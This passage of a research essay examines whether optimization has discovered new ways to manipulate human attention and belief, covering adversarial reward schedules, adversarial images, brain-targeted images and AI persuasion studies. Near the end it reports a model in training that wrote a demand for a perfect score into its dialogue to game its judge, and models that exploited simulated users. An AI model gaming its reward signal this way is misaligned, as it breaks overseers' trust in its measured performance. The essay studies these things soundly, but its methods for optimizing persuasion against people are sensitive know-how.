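But the first clip may have been an accident, made when a phone stopped recording too early. Suppose the ranking promoted it because people replayed it, other creators copied its length without knowing why it did well, and nobody at the company noticed. Then no one intended the technique at any stage, and selection turned a mistake into something repeatable. This would be about as strong a case of discovery by optimization as a commercial platform could offer, although an older precedent could still show that it was a rediscovery.

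Platforms have much of the evidence needed to distinguish these histories. A company could find the first thousand uploads that used a format, check how the ranking system treated each one, and ask the creators what they intended. It would have to ask early, because creators who made money from an accident have an incentive to remember it as deliberate.

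## Laboratory searches that start without human techniques

It is much harder to argue that a human had the idea first when an exploit comes from a laboratory search than when it comes from a commercial platform, where some creator could always have thought of it earlier. Such a search starts with the pixels of a photograph, or a timetable of one-cent rewards, and changes them to shift a response that researchers defined in advance. People choose the task and the goal, and they supply the data from which the program learns how people behave, but they don't give it a technique or any examples to copy, such as creators' work or old sales letters.

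### Tinbergen's gulls

The idea that an experiment can find a cue stronger than anything in ordinary life is older than these programs. Herring gull chicks peck at a red patch on their parent's yellow beak. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) describes how the biologist Niko Tinbergen studied this behaviour by varying the patch's presence, colour and position. In 1950 he and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its tip than at a parent's bill. Biologists call such an exaggerated cue a supernormal stimulus.

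A gull's bill has to catch food as well as attract pecks, which limits how far evolution can exaggerate it, whereas the rod only had to attract pecks. Human persuaders have limits too, since nobody can adjust 200,000 colour values in a photograph one at a time. A search without those limits might find stronger cues for people as well.

The gull experiment is only a model for such a discovery, because Tinbergen and Perdeck thought of the rod themselves. The effect may also depend on the species. Hailman tried a long, thin bill on another gull species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. The standard bill and a more pointed one drew significantly more pecks than a rounded or very short one, but the long, thin bill did not draw unusually many.

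### Searching through reward timetables

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the search and tested the results on people. In the first of their three tasks, a person chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. A smiley face meant the choice had earned a cent, and a sad face meant it hadn't. Before each choice, a program called the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square while trying to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

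These rules allow an enormous number of timetables:

$$\binom{100}{25}^2 \approx 6 \times 10^{46}$$

Testing even a tiny fraction of them on people would take far too long, so the researchers first built a stand-in. They trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary, using data published by Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. Training adjusted the network's parameters $\Theta$ to minimize

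$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi_t^n(a_t^n)$$

where $\pi_t^n(a_t^n)$ is the probability that the network gave to the choice person $n$ actually made on trial $t$. The better it predicts people's choices, the lower this sum.

The researchers then froze the network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, with a reward each time the simulated person chose the target. Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated people. Both options had equal rewards, so a naive baseline is 50%, and about three-quarters of the effect above that baseline carried over to real people.

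Dezfouli and colleagues worked out the adversary's tactics from simulations. In one simulation, the adversary rewarded the target square continuously until the simulated person settled on it, then only some of the time, which saved rewards for later. Meanwhile, it used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. If the person strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. In another simulation, the person tended to try the other square once and go straight back. The adversary put a reward on that square just after each visit, so the person never received one there.

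Some of these tactics depended on how people in particular choose. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a textbook rule in which the chooser keeps an estimate $Q$ of each option's value and updates it after each reward $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the estimate changes. That adversary steered Q-learners to the target 73.4% of the time, but steered the network that imitated people there only 58.1% of the time. Most of the success against the human-trained network therefore came from regularities that this rule leaves out. These regularities are a kind of residual, though the researchers subtracted only one simple theory, not everything people know.

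### A rule that people designed

"Well-timed rewards" is too broad a description to show that the adversary only rediscovered what animal trainers already know, because it fits all $6 \times 10^{46}$ timetables, including those that would have failed.

A stronger objection comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein launched on the same kind of task, with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem designed their entry, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), around the idea that people like finding a pattern and dislike seeing it break (*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, 2025). One of the designers writes in *Behind RaCaS* that he and Amsalem were still PhD students when they came across the competition.

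RaCaS rewards the target at regular intervals that gradually lengthen. If the person tries the other square, the pattern stops and begins again only when they return to the target. RaCaS assigns the other square's rewards while the person is following the pattern, and leaves any remaining ones for the final trials.

The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time, nearly the same as the adversary's 70%. If individual results varied by a similar amount in both studies, the true difference could be about three percentage points either way. So two research groups got much the same result, one using a psychological idea and the other an automated search.

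RaCaS also shows that this kind of influence can work against people's interests. People who chose the target 40–60% of the time averaged 28 rewards, and the rest averaged 24.6.

The competition's organizers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that an approach based on mathematical models of choice was the most successful. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that both versions of RaCaS beat every other entry. The two papers may be ranking different sets of entries, because the competition had one track for fixed timetables and another for programs that, like RaCaS, respond to each choice. Either way, a rule that people designed did as well as the adversary.

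RaCaS isn't a precedent for the adversary's technique, because its designers published it in 2025 and the two techniques differ. After a stray choice, RaCaS withdraws the pattern, while the adversary gives more rewards. Most of what the adversary did has older precedents. Animal trainers also reward every success at first and then cut back. The adversary used up unwanted rewards much as a broadcaster that has to carry a rival's advertisement runs it at four in the morning. It is harder to find a precedent for rewarding a square just after the person leaves it, because a human persuader would need to predict each switch. Researchers could measure how much this trick contributed by banning it and seeing how far the 70% fell.

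### Lapses and early payouts

The second task measured lapses of attention more directly. People pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, and had to hold back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how a particular person was responding.

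Dezfouli and colleagues trained the stand-in on data from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary's order on 139 people. Those 139 made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. The researchers tested the adversary's order after collecting the random-order data, so differences between the two groups of people could explain some of the gap.

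The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were making more mistakes. It still had to spread them out, because a cluster would have put people on alert. People who lead games of Simon Says use this technique. They give commands that players should obey until the players are obeying automatically, then slip in one that they shouldn't.

The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and sent some of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to send back. The researchers trained a stand-in on 232 people who had received random repayments, then used it to train two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the final earnings equal. They tested the first on 209 people and the second on 155. The earnings-maximizing adversary earned significantly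 more than the fair adversary or random repayment did, and the fair adversary left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two did.

The profit-seeking adversary began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and sent nothing back in the last round. Swindlers have long let a victim win early on, and some call the first payout "the convincer". The fair adversary also overpaid at first when investments were small. If a person sends $I$ units, the two players come out of the round level when the adversary repays a share of

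$$f = \frac{4I - 20}{6I}$$

With an investment of 10 units, repaying a one-third share makes the outcome equal. Below 5 units the required share is negative, so no repayment can close the gap. The fair adversary had to win larger investments before it could equalize the outcome. The same opening moves can therefore serve an honest purpose, and whether they are an exploit depends on what happens later.

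*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) applies a similar method to something closer to everyday advice. Its researchers modelled how people respond to explanations of an AI's predictions, then altered the explanations to push people towards decisions biased against certain protected groups. Everybody saw the same predictions. Explanations of this kind show how much each fact counted towards a prediction, so altering them changes which facts are emphasized. Lawyers and salespeople have always emphasized convenient facts, so the technique would be new only if it produced a pattern of emphasis that they would not have chosen.

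### Images that shift judgements

The best evidence of a cue without precedent comes from adversarial images, which are pictures altered to make image-recognition software give a wrong answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such images also affect people. They started with a photograph $X$ and searched for an altered version $X_{\text{adv}}$ that ten networks would assign to a chosen wrong category:

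$$\min_{X_{\text{adv}}} \; -\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid X_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|X_{\text{adv}} - X\|_\infty = \varepsilon$$

The condition limits the change in each colour value to at most $\varepsilon$, which was 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. A change of this size is visible, but it doesn't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

The researchers showed 38 people each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of random patterns to cut off further processing. The participants then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength but breaks its alignment with the photograph. People made more errors with the aligned pattern. In a later analysis, the 95% confidence interval for the increase was 4 to 9 percentage points.

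In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the targeted animal more than half the time, so the alteration biased their choices rather than only making the image harder to recognise.

People who could look for as long as they liked generally weren't fooled. But Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a smaller effect even when the pictures stayed on the screen until the person answered. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. No colour value changed by more than 2 to 16 levels.

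In the most convincing of these experiments, 389 people saw pairs of images in which one version was altered towards one wrong category and the other towards a different one. They saw the same pair under both questions, such as "more cat-like" and "more truck-like", and their answers shifted with the question, so they were not simply picking the more distorted picture. Averaged over all strengths of alteration, they chose the version the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of at most 2 levels, they chose it 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

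According to Google DeepMind (2024), participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. A human retoucher judges a change by looking at it, and so would have great difficulty finding a cue like this.

A simple calculation shows why no one would be likely to find it by chance either. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has $n = 196{,}608$ colour values. Suppose a viewer scores "cat" by adding up these values, each weighted by either $+w$ or $-w$. A pattern that moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that favours "cat" raises the score by $n\varepsilon w$. A random pattern of the same strength typically shifts it by only $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon w$. The ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 443, so a random pattern would need changes of nearly 900 levels to match an optimized one with changes of 2, but the scale only goes up to 255. Neither networks nor people are this simple,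 but the results for the flipped patterns are consistent with the calculation. They changed the answers of two test networks for fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the aligned patterns succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

Some researchers doubt that people and machines have much in common in how they see adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often work out how a machine would label them. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. With better controls, agreement dropped to near chance. Their criticism came before the 2023 experiments and concerned more conspicuous images. Still, the 2023 results may have a more modest explanation,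 which is that the altered photograph contains faint cat-like edges and textures and people respond to those.

Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this. People preferred the patterns with more edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. An illustrator who wanted a vase to look slightly like a cat would also add cat-like edges, but would make them easy to see. Adding them so faintly that viewers dismiss them as noise seems to have no precedent. The market researcher James Vicary claimed in 1957 to have raised popcorn sales with messages flashed too briefly to notice, but he later admitted that he had too little data. His claim is evidence that people wanted to influence viewers with unnoticed cues, but not that anyone had a cue that worked.

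### Images built to drive the brain

Other researchers optimize pictures for a predicted response in the brain. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), researchers made images that a model predicted would excite particular brain regions, then showed them to people in a brain scanner. In each of two people, four of the five targeted regions responded more to the images made for them than to the other images. Images based on predictions averaged across four people also worked on four others.

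These images mostly had features that matched what neuroscientists already knew about each region, such as the one that responds to faces. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) reports the same result for images generated by a different method. Its researchers made 200 images for each group of regions, and the best ones showed the categories that earlier studies had reported. The search started without any advice from persuaders and arrived at categories such as faces and bodies, which advertisers have long put in their pictures.

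This is good evidence of rediscovery, but the methods also made that finding more likely. The second study used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns from existing pictures, so it tends to produce recognizable things. People also judged the results by eye, and they will probably call something face-like in an odd image a face.

A fairer test would compare the artificial images with the best photographs. *NeuroVolve* (2025) has a useful design for this, although it used the design to check what the images contained. For each person and brain region, it generated 1,000 images and kept the 100 with the highest predicted response. One comparison set held the 100 photographs with the strongest measured response in that person, and another held the 100 with the highest predicted response out of 10,000. Choosing images by a model's prediction also selects for the model's mistakes, so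 only new scans could show that the artificial images were supernormal.

Work on memory has a similar limitation. *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) cites an attempt to make pictures more memorable by style transfer, which gives one image the look of another. If the look comes from a painting, a person supplied part of the candidate.

### The three criteria applied

| Case | No precedent | Only under optimization | No designer's intent |
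|---|---|---|---|
| Red rod for gull chicks | Met among gulls, since no parent has such a bill | Not met: people made it by hand | Not met: biologists chose the models |
| Reward timetables | Not met for most tactics | Doubtful: a human rule did as well | Met: researchers set only the goal and the rules |
| Timing of rare shapes | Not met: Simon Says | Unclear: nobody compared it with an order people devised | Met |
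| Repayments in the investment game | Not met: swindlers' early payouts | Not met: swindlers do it unaided | Met |
| Faintly altered photographs | Probably met | Largely met: flipped patterns lose most of the effect on networks | Met: researchers set the category and the size limit |
| Images for brain regions | Not met: familiar categories such as faces | Not met: ordinary photographs show the same things | Mostly met: researchers chose the region |

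Only the altered photographs do well on all three, and it is doubtful that they exploit attention at all. Participants were asked what a picture resembled, and nobody showed that they looked longer, clicked, or changed their minds about anything they cared about. Choosing between two squares is closer to staying and clicking, but those participants had agreed to keep choosing and had nothing else on the screen to look at.

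The size of the image effect also depends on the setting. The 2023 experiments used two versions of one photograph, so no other difference between the images could affect the answer. The faintest pattern shifted choices from 50:50 to 52:48. If such a pattern could make a picture more appealing and changed the odds by the same proportion, adding it to a thumbnail that 90% of people already preferred to another would raise its share only to about 90.7%. People would not notice this change in their own behaviour. A platform could detect it with about 15,000 people in each test group, and would have a reason to keep the pattern if adding it had no drawbacks.

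A different experiment could test whether a faint pattern can affect appeal, or how long people look. Elsayed and colleagues point out that networks can already predict where people's eyes will rest. Researchers could use such a network to alter photographs by at most 2 levels to raise the predicted looking time. They could then mix these with unaltered photographs and track people's eyes as they look, without asking them any question. As a control, they could use the same patterns upside down. If the upright patterns held people's gaze for longer, the researchers could give retouchers the original photographs and a week to match the result by hand.

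## What the record implies about more capable AI

Nobody has yet shown that optimization found a way of holding attention that people didn't already have. The closest evidence is the set of faintly altered photographs, which only changed what people said a picture looked like. This record is commonly read in three ways, which lead to different expectations of AI systems that are better than today's at choosing what to say to people.

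### Three readings

The *full-repertoire view* is that optimization keeps rediscovering old techniques because few others exist. People have competed for each other's money, votes and faith for thousands of years, and they could copy tricks that worked in other towns.

The best argument for this view is independent rediscovery, which is more informative than finding nothing. Suppose two people proofread a manuscript separately. If the second finds 30 errors and the first had already marked all of them, there are probably few left. Similarly, if a search that knew nothing about human persuasion found 30 techniques and all of them had precedents, we could be 95% confident that at most about 10% of the techniques it could find are new to humans.

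*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) similarly notes that AlphaZero learned chess without human games and became far better than any grandmaster, yet its play mostly agreed with human theory and it found no secret shortcuts to winning. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) mention influential theories that put hard psychological limits on how far anyone can persuade people. This claim is slightly different, because the limit could be low even if many undiscovered techniques could reach it.

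Recent work on persuasion fits the full-repertoire view fairly well. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), AI-written advertisements beat human ones by 18.2 percentage points overall, and by about 25 points when they appealed to authority or consensus. They had no advantage when they appealed to scarcity, which the study attributes to shoppers having learned to resist high-pressure selling. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained models to persuade simulated listeners. The models seemed to improve by emphasizing causes, anticipating counterarguments and handling weak evidence more carefully, all of which is standard debating advice.

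The *weak-search view* is that the record is empty because few people have searched properly. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch's definition of persuasion includes hijacking attention and discovering new ideologies, which experiments on policy debates don't test. *Risks from AI persuasion* makes a case for treating persuasive AI as a somewhat separate danger from power-seeking AI, though its author is unsure whether this danger is best seen as a distinct threat.

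Some people in the industry expect much more. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2023 prediction that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. It also quotes an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk expects many people, perhaps including himself, to get "one-shotted" by persuasive superintelligences. If one message could do that to most people, there would be a very important method of persuasion that humans had not found.

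The *known-techniques view* is that novelty matters less than the other two views imply, because a machine can beat experts with techniques they already know. The main evidence comes from the 2026 debating experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy stance supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the 2025 study, they expected near-future gains to come mostly from training and prompting that help models use information, and less from larger models or personalization. On this view, someone worried about an election should care about how many conversations a campaign can afford rather than whether its chatbot uses a new technique.

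### What an empty record is worth

The full-repertoire and weak-search views disagree mainly about one number. Here, let $s$ be the chance that past searches would have found and recognized a new exploit if any exist. By the same formula as for an empty search for precedents, finding none changes a starting probability of 50% to

$$P(\text{some exist} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If $s$ is 0.1, the probability falls only to 47%. If $s$ is 0.9, it falls to 9%.

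To find a new exploit, a search needs a candidate that contains it, feedback good enough to pick that candidate out, and somebody who notices that the technique is new. The table gives a rough guess at the chance of meeting each condition for the four main kinds of search. Multiplying the chances in a row gives $s$ for that kind of search.

| Search | Some candidate contains it | Feedback picks it out | Somebody recognizes it | $s$ |
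|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline tests | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Recommenders | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Language models trained to persuade | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Laboratory searches | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

A new technique could get into Upworthy's tests only if an editor happened to think of it. Recommenders are more likely to find one because they choose among uploads from millions of creators, some of whom may discover new techniques by accident. Language models could in principle write anything, but training usually keeps them close to human text. The laboratory searches started without human techniques, but they covered only very narrow tasks, such as choosing between two squares.

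The quality of feedback varies even more. When the average click rate is 1.35%, a tester needs to show each of two headlines about 120,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting that one's click rate is 10% higher than the other's. Upworthy showed each headline about 3,590 times on average. A large platform can collect enough showings within minutes. Vendrov and Nixon, in an essay on making recommenders serve their users better, estimate that people used Facebook for about a billion hours a day in 2017. Most of the language models were trained on feedback from simulated people, or from a reward model that was right only slightly more than half the time.

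Hardly anyone examined the results of these searches for new techniques. Platforms measured whether engagement rose but rarely investigated why, and audits of trained language models mostly tested for lists of known behaviours. Only the laboratory researchers regularly analysed what their programs had learned.

If the four searches are independent, the chance $s$ that at least one would have succeeded is about 0.12, which leaves the probability that new exploits exist at 47%. Doubling $s$ to 0.24 would give 43%, so the result would change little even if the guesses were badly wrong. A sceptic who started at 20% would now be at 18%. The weak-search view is therefore right that finding nothing should barely change anyone's mind.

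Judging by the table, researchers could also learn more without running another search. If they studied the formats that platforms already promote, and everything else these searches had produced, carefully enough to recognize nine out of ten new techniques, $s$ would rise to about 0.43, and finding nothing would lower the probability to 36%.

Rediscovery could support the full-repertoire view, but most of these searches were not independent of human practice. Language models, for example, had already learned from human examples. The laboratory searches are better evidence because they were more independent, but there are few of them, and two produced something for which a precedent is hard to find. The full-repertoire view therefore has less support than the long list of rediscoveries suggests.

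### Choosing an item and planning a conversation

Even a thorough study of recommenders might reveal little about systems that work differently. A ranker can only choose from existing items, so it can't show the item that would hold a user's attention best if nobody has posted it.

A system that writes its own messages isn't limited to a fixed pool of them. If it also has a model of the listener, it can compare thousands of drafts by their predicted effect and send only one, so the listener never sees the rejected drafts. A copywriter does this too, but with far fewer drafts and usually for an average reader.

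Planning lets a system choose a message for what it makes possible later. Suppose an argument made straight away moves a listener by 4 points and a follow-up moves them by another 2. Asking what worries them doesn't move them at all, but their answer makes possible an argument that moves them by 10. A system that picks each message for its immediate effect gains 6 points, while one that looks two messages ahead gains 10. A recommender can also learn to look ahead, but it can only arrange items that already exist.

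It isn't clear that today's language models do much of this planning when they persuade. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with human persuaders, both when they were told the listener's state of mind and when they had to work it out. The experiment in which people persuaded people had only 184 usable trials, including those with o3, which is too few to settle the matter. But if models can persuade without this planning, as the paper's title says, we can learn little from the AI's wins over debaters about what a system that planned well could do.

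Some people therefore object to using recommenders as evidence about advanced AI in either direction. They argue that a system that writes its own content might produce new exploits even if recommenders haven't. They also argue that harm from recommenders doesn't show that a planning system would cause the same harm, because a recommender doesn't plan to manipulate anybody.

The best reason not to dismiss recommenders entirely is their scale. Vendrov and Nixon describe them as one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world, with thousands of engineers and a large share of global computing power behind them. They were arguing that work on recommenders would help with the safety of advanced AI, and later accepted that the evidence of harm was weak. But the scale they describe is also relevant to whether recommenders have discovered new exploits.

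If some simple cue could hold most people's attention against their will, one of the billions of uploads would probably have included it by chance, and the ranking would have spread it. We would probably have noticed an effect that large even without looking for it. The recommenders' record is therefore reasonable evidence against powerful exploits that are simple enough to find by chance, but it is almost no evidence about exploits that need 200,000 precise changes to a picture, or ten messages in the right order for one particular person.

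### Why chess and mathematics went further

Search has already gone beyond human practice in chess, where Schut and colleagues found ideas in AlphaZero's games that seemed to be missing from human games. A chess program gets a clear result after every game and can play millions of games against itself without waiting for a person.

AI developers claimed similar progress in mathematics in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved a famous problem about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related equations: "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the institute that offers the prize said the problem had "apparently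 been settled" but that it would take its time reviewing it.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it about a day later. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof.

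No feedback on persuasion is nearly this good. The debating experiments imply that individual conversations vary by roughly 20 points around their average on a 100-point scale. With that much variation, a researcher needs about 6,300 conversations in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a technique that adds one point. At 14 minutes each, testing one idea takes about 2,900 hours of conversation. Unlike a correct proof, the answer might also go out of date, because people learn to resist a technique.

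Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can also split a problem into small pieces, solve each one and reassemble them, knowing that each piece is correct. A persuader can't check a conversation one message at a time, because the third message may be good only if it follows the first two.

Clicks and watch time are somewhere in between. A platform can count them exactly, cheaply and in huge numbers, but the counts don't measure whether people were glad they watched. So if optimization does find a new exploit, that exploit is more likely to keep people watching than to change their beliefs.

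Even in mathematics, exact feedback doesn't show how much of a method is new. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten said he believed that ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. This seems to fit the known-techniques view, with a machine doing more skilled work than the few people in the field could.

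The Riemann proof may contain more that is new, but nobody has read all of it. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports one idea that Alpöge credits to Claude, which was how long to make a chain of technical steps called theta lifts. Readable explanations can also be unreliable. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a solution.

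### Whether simulated people could supply the feedback

A developer could avoid the cost of human feedback by testing messages on simulated people, who reply in seconds and never get tired. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained models against simulated people, and even small models became much more persuasive in that setting. A persuader trained in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also succeeded against simulated people based on models that were not used in its training. That rules out some tricks that work only on the models used in training, but different simulations can share mistakes.

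Some simulated people are becoming quite lifelike. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore (2026) built one that tracks its beliefs during a conversation. It scored 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary language models. But *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that much more capable models, including GPT-5, were not much better than a small one at imitating particular users.

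A simulation that is accurate on average can still mislead a search. *DiPS* (2026) tested ways of persuading residents to evacuate, first on simulated residents and then on people playing the same characters. Overall acceptance rates were similar, but for several characters the results reversed. The method being tested did worse in simulation although it worked on people, so a search that relied on the simulation might have discarded it.

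Optimization makes this worse because it selects for behavior that exploits the simulation's mistakes. In *OdysSim* (2026), a model in training wrote into its dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect, which raised its score from the model judging it. The researchers detected such tricks in 20–25% of cases before they added a penalty, which brought the rate close to zero. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks for a simulated user. When the simulated user's replies hardly varied, the agents earned more reward in training but got worse at the tasks. More varied replies reduced the problem.

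A stronger simulation can catch some of these tricks. The models in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) learned to win over a small judge with long replies and needless repetition, but these worked less well on a much more capable model. This suggests trying any surprising technique on a different simulation as a simple check before testing it on people.

Simulated people are probably most useful for choosing what to test on real ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 candidate messages works on people, and a simulation passes 90% of those and 5% of the rest. About 1 in 57 of the messages that pass will then work, so researchers need far fewer human tests. But if an exploit depends on a human weakness that the simulation lacks, messages that use it will pass no more often than useless ones, and the simulation won't help find it.

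The weaknesses in a simulation therefore depend heavily on how researchers build it. One built from published theories of persuasion can contain only the weaknesses in those theories, while one trained on people's actual choices may also contain regularities that nobody has described, as Dezfouli and colleagues' model of human choosers seems to have. A platform with billions of recorded choices could build a much better simulation for attention than anyone has built for persuasion, and would have good commercial reasons to.

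### What each view predicts

If the full-repertoire view is right, more capable systems will improve at familiar techniques over the next few years, and the gains will start to flatten. Careful audits will keep finding precedents. Human persuaders with time to prepare will stay roughly level with a machine limited to their speed.

It would count against this view if a search that used real human responses, but no human techniques, found a cue that made people watch for much longer, and the effect held up with new audiences. Experienced advertisers would also have to be unable to recognize the cue or match its effect by other means. Several such cases from unrelated searches would show that the repertoire is missing a great deal, but one would not.

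The weak-search view predicts that new techniques will appear once developers combine systems that write their own candidates with large amounts of human feedback. The first ones should affect watch time and other behaviour that platforms can easily count. This view could become impossible to disprove, because whenever a search finds nothing new, its supporters can say the search was too weak.

Researchers can agree before a search begins on $s$, the chance that it would find a new exploit if one exists. They could estimate $s$ by withholding ten known techniques and counting how many the search recovers, though this estimate would probably be too high. If three independent searches each had an $s$ of 0.5 and all found nothing, someone who was initially 50% confident that new exploits exist should lower that to 11%. This would count against the view that earlier searches were too weak to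 find them.

On the known-techniques view, AI will gain influence wherever long conversations are cheap to run, even if nobody finds a new technique. Its supporters would have to change their minds if an AI limited to human speed and length beat prepared experts by a wide margin, because speed could no longer explain the lead.

If AI had no more effect than ordinary canvassing in a large campaign, that would cast doubt on whether its success in experiments carries over to the world. Tadepalli argues that it is already failing to carry over, because an AI can win an argument but can't make people listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the same concern in 2025, because long conversations full of information may be the hardest kind to get people to have.

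Participants in the debating experiments were paid and had already agreed to give their attention, which is a serious problem for the known-techniques view. A persuader outside the laboratory must first win the attention of people who can close the window at any moment, and the experiments don't show that AI is better at this than an advertiser. A campaign could test this by sending randomly chosen voters invitations from either AI or experienced canvassers and counting how many are still talking after ten minutes.
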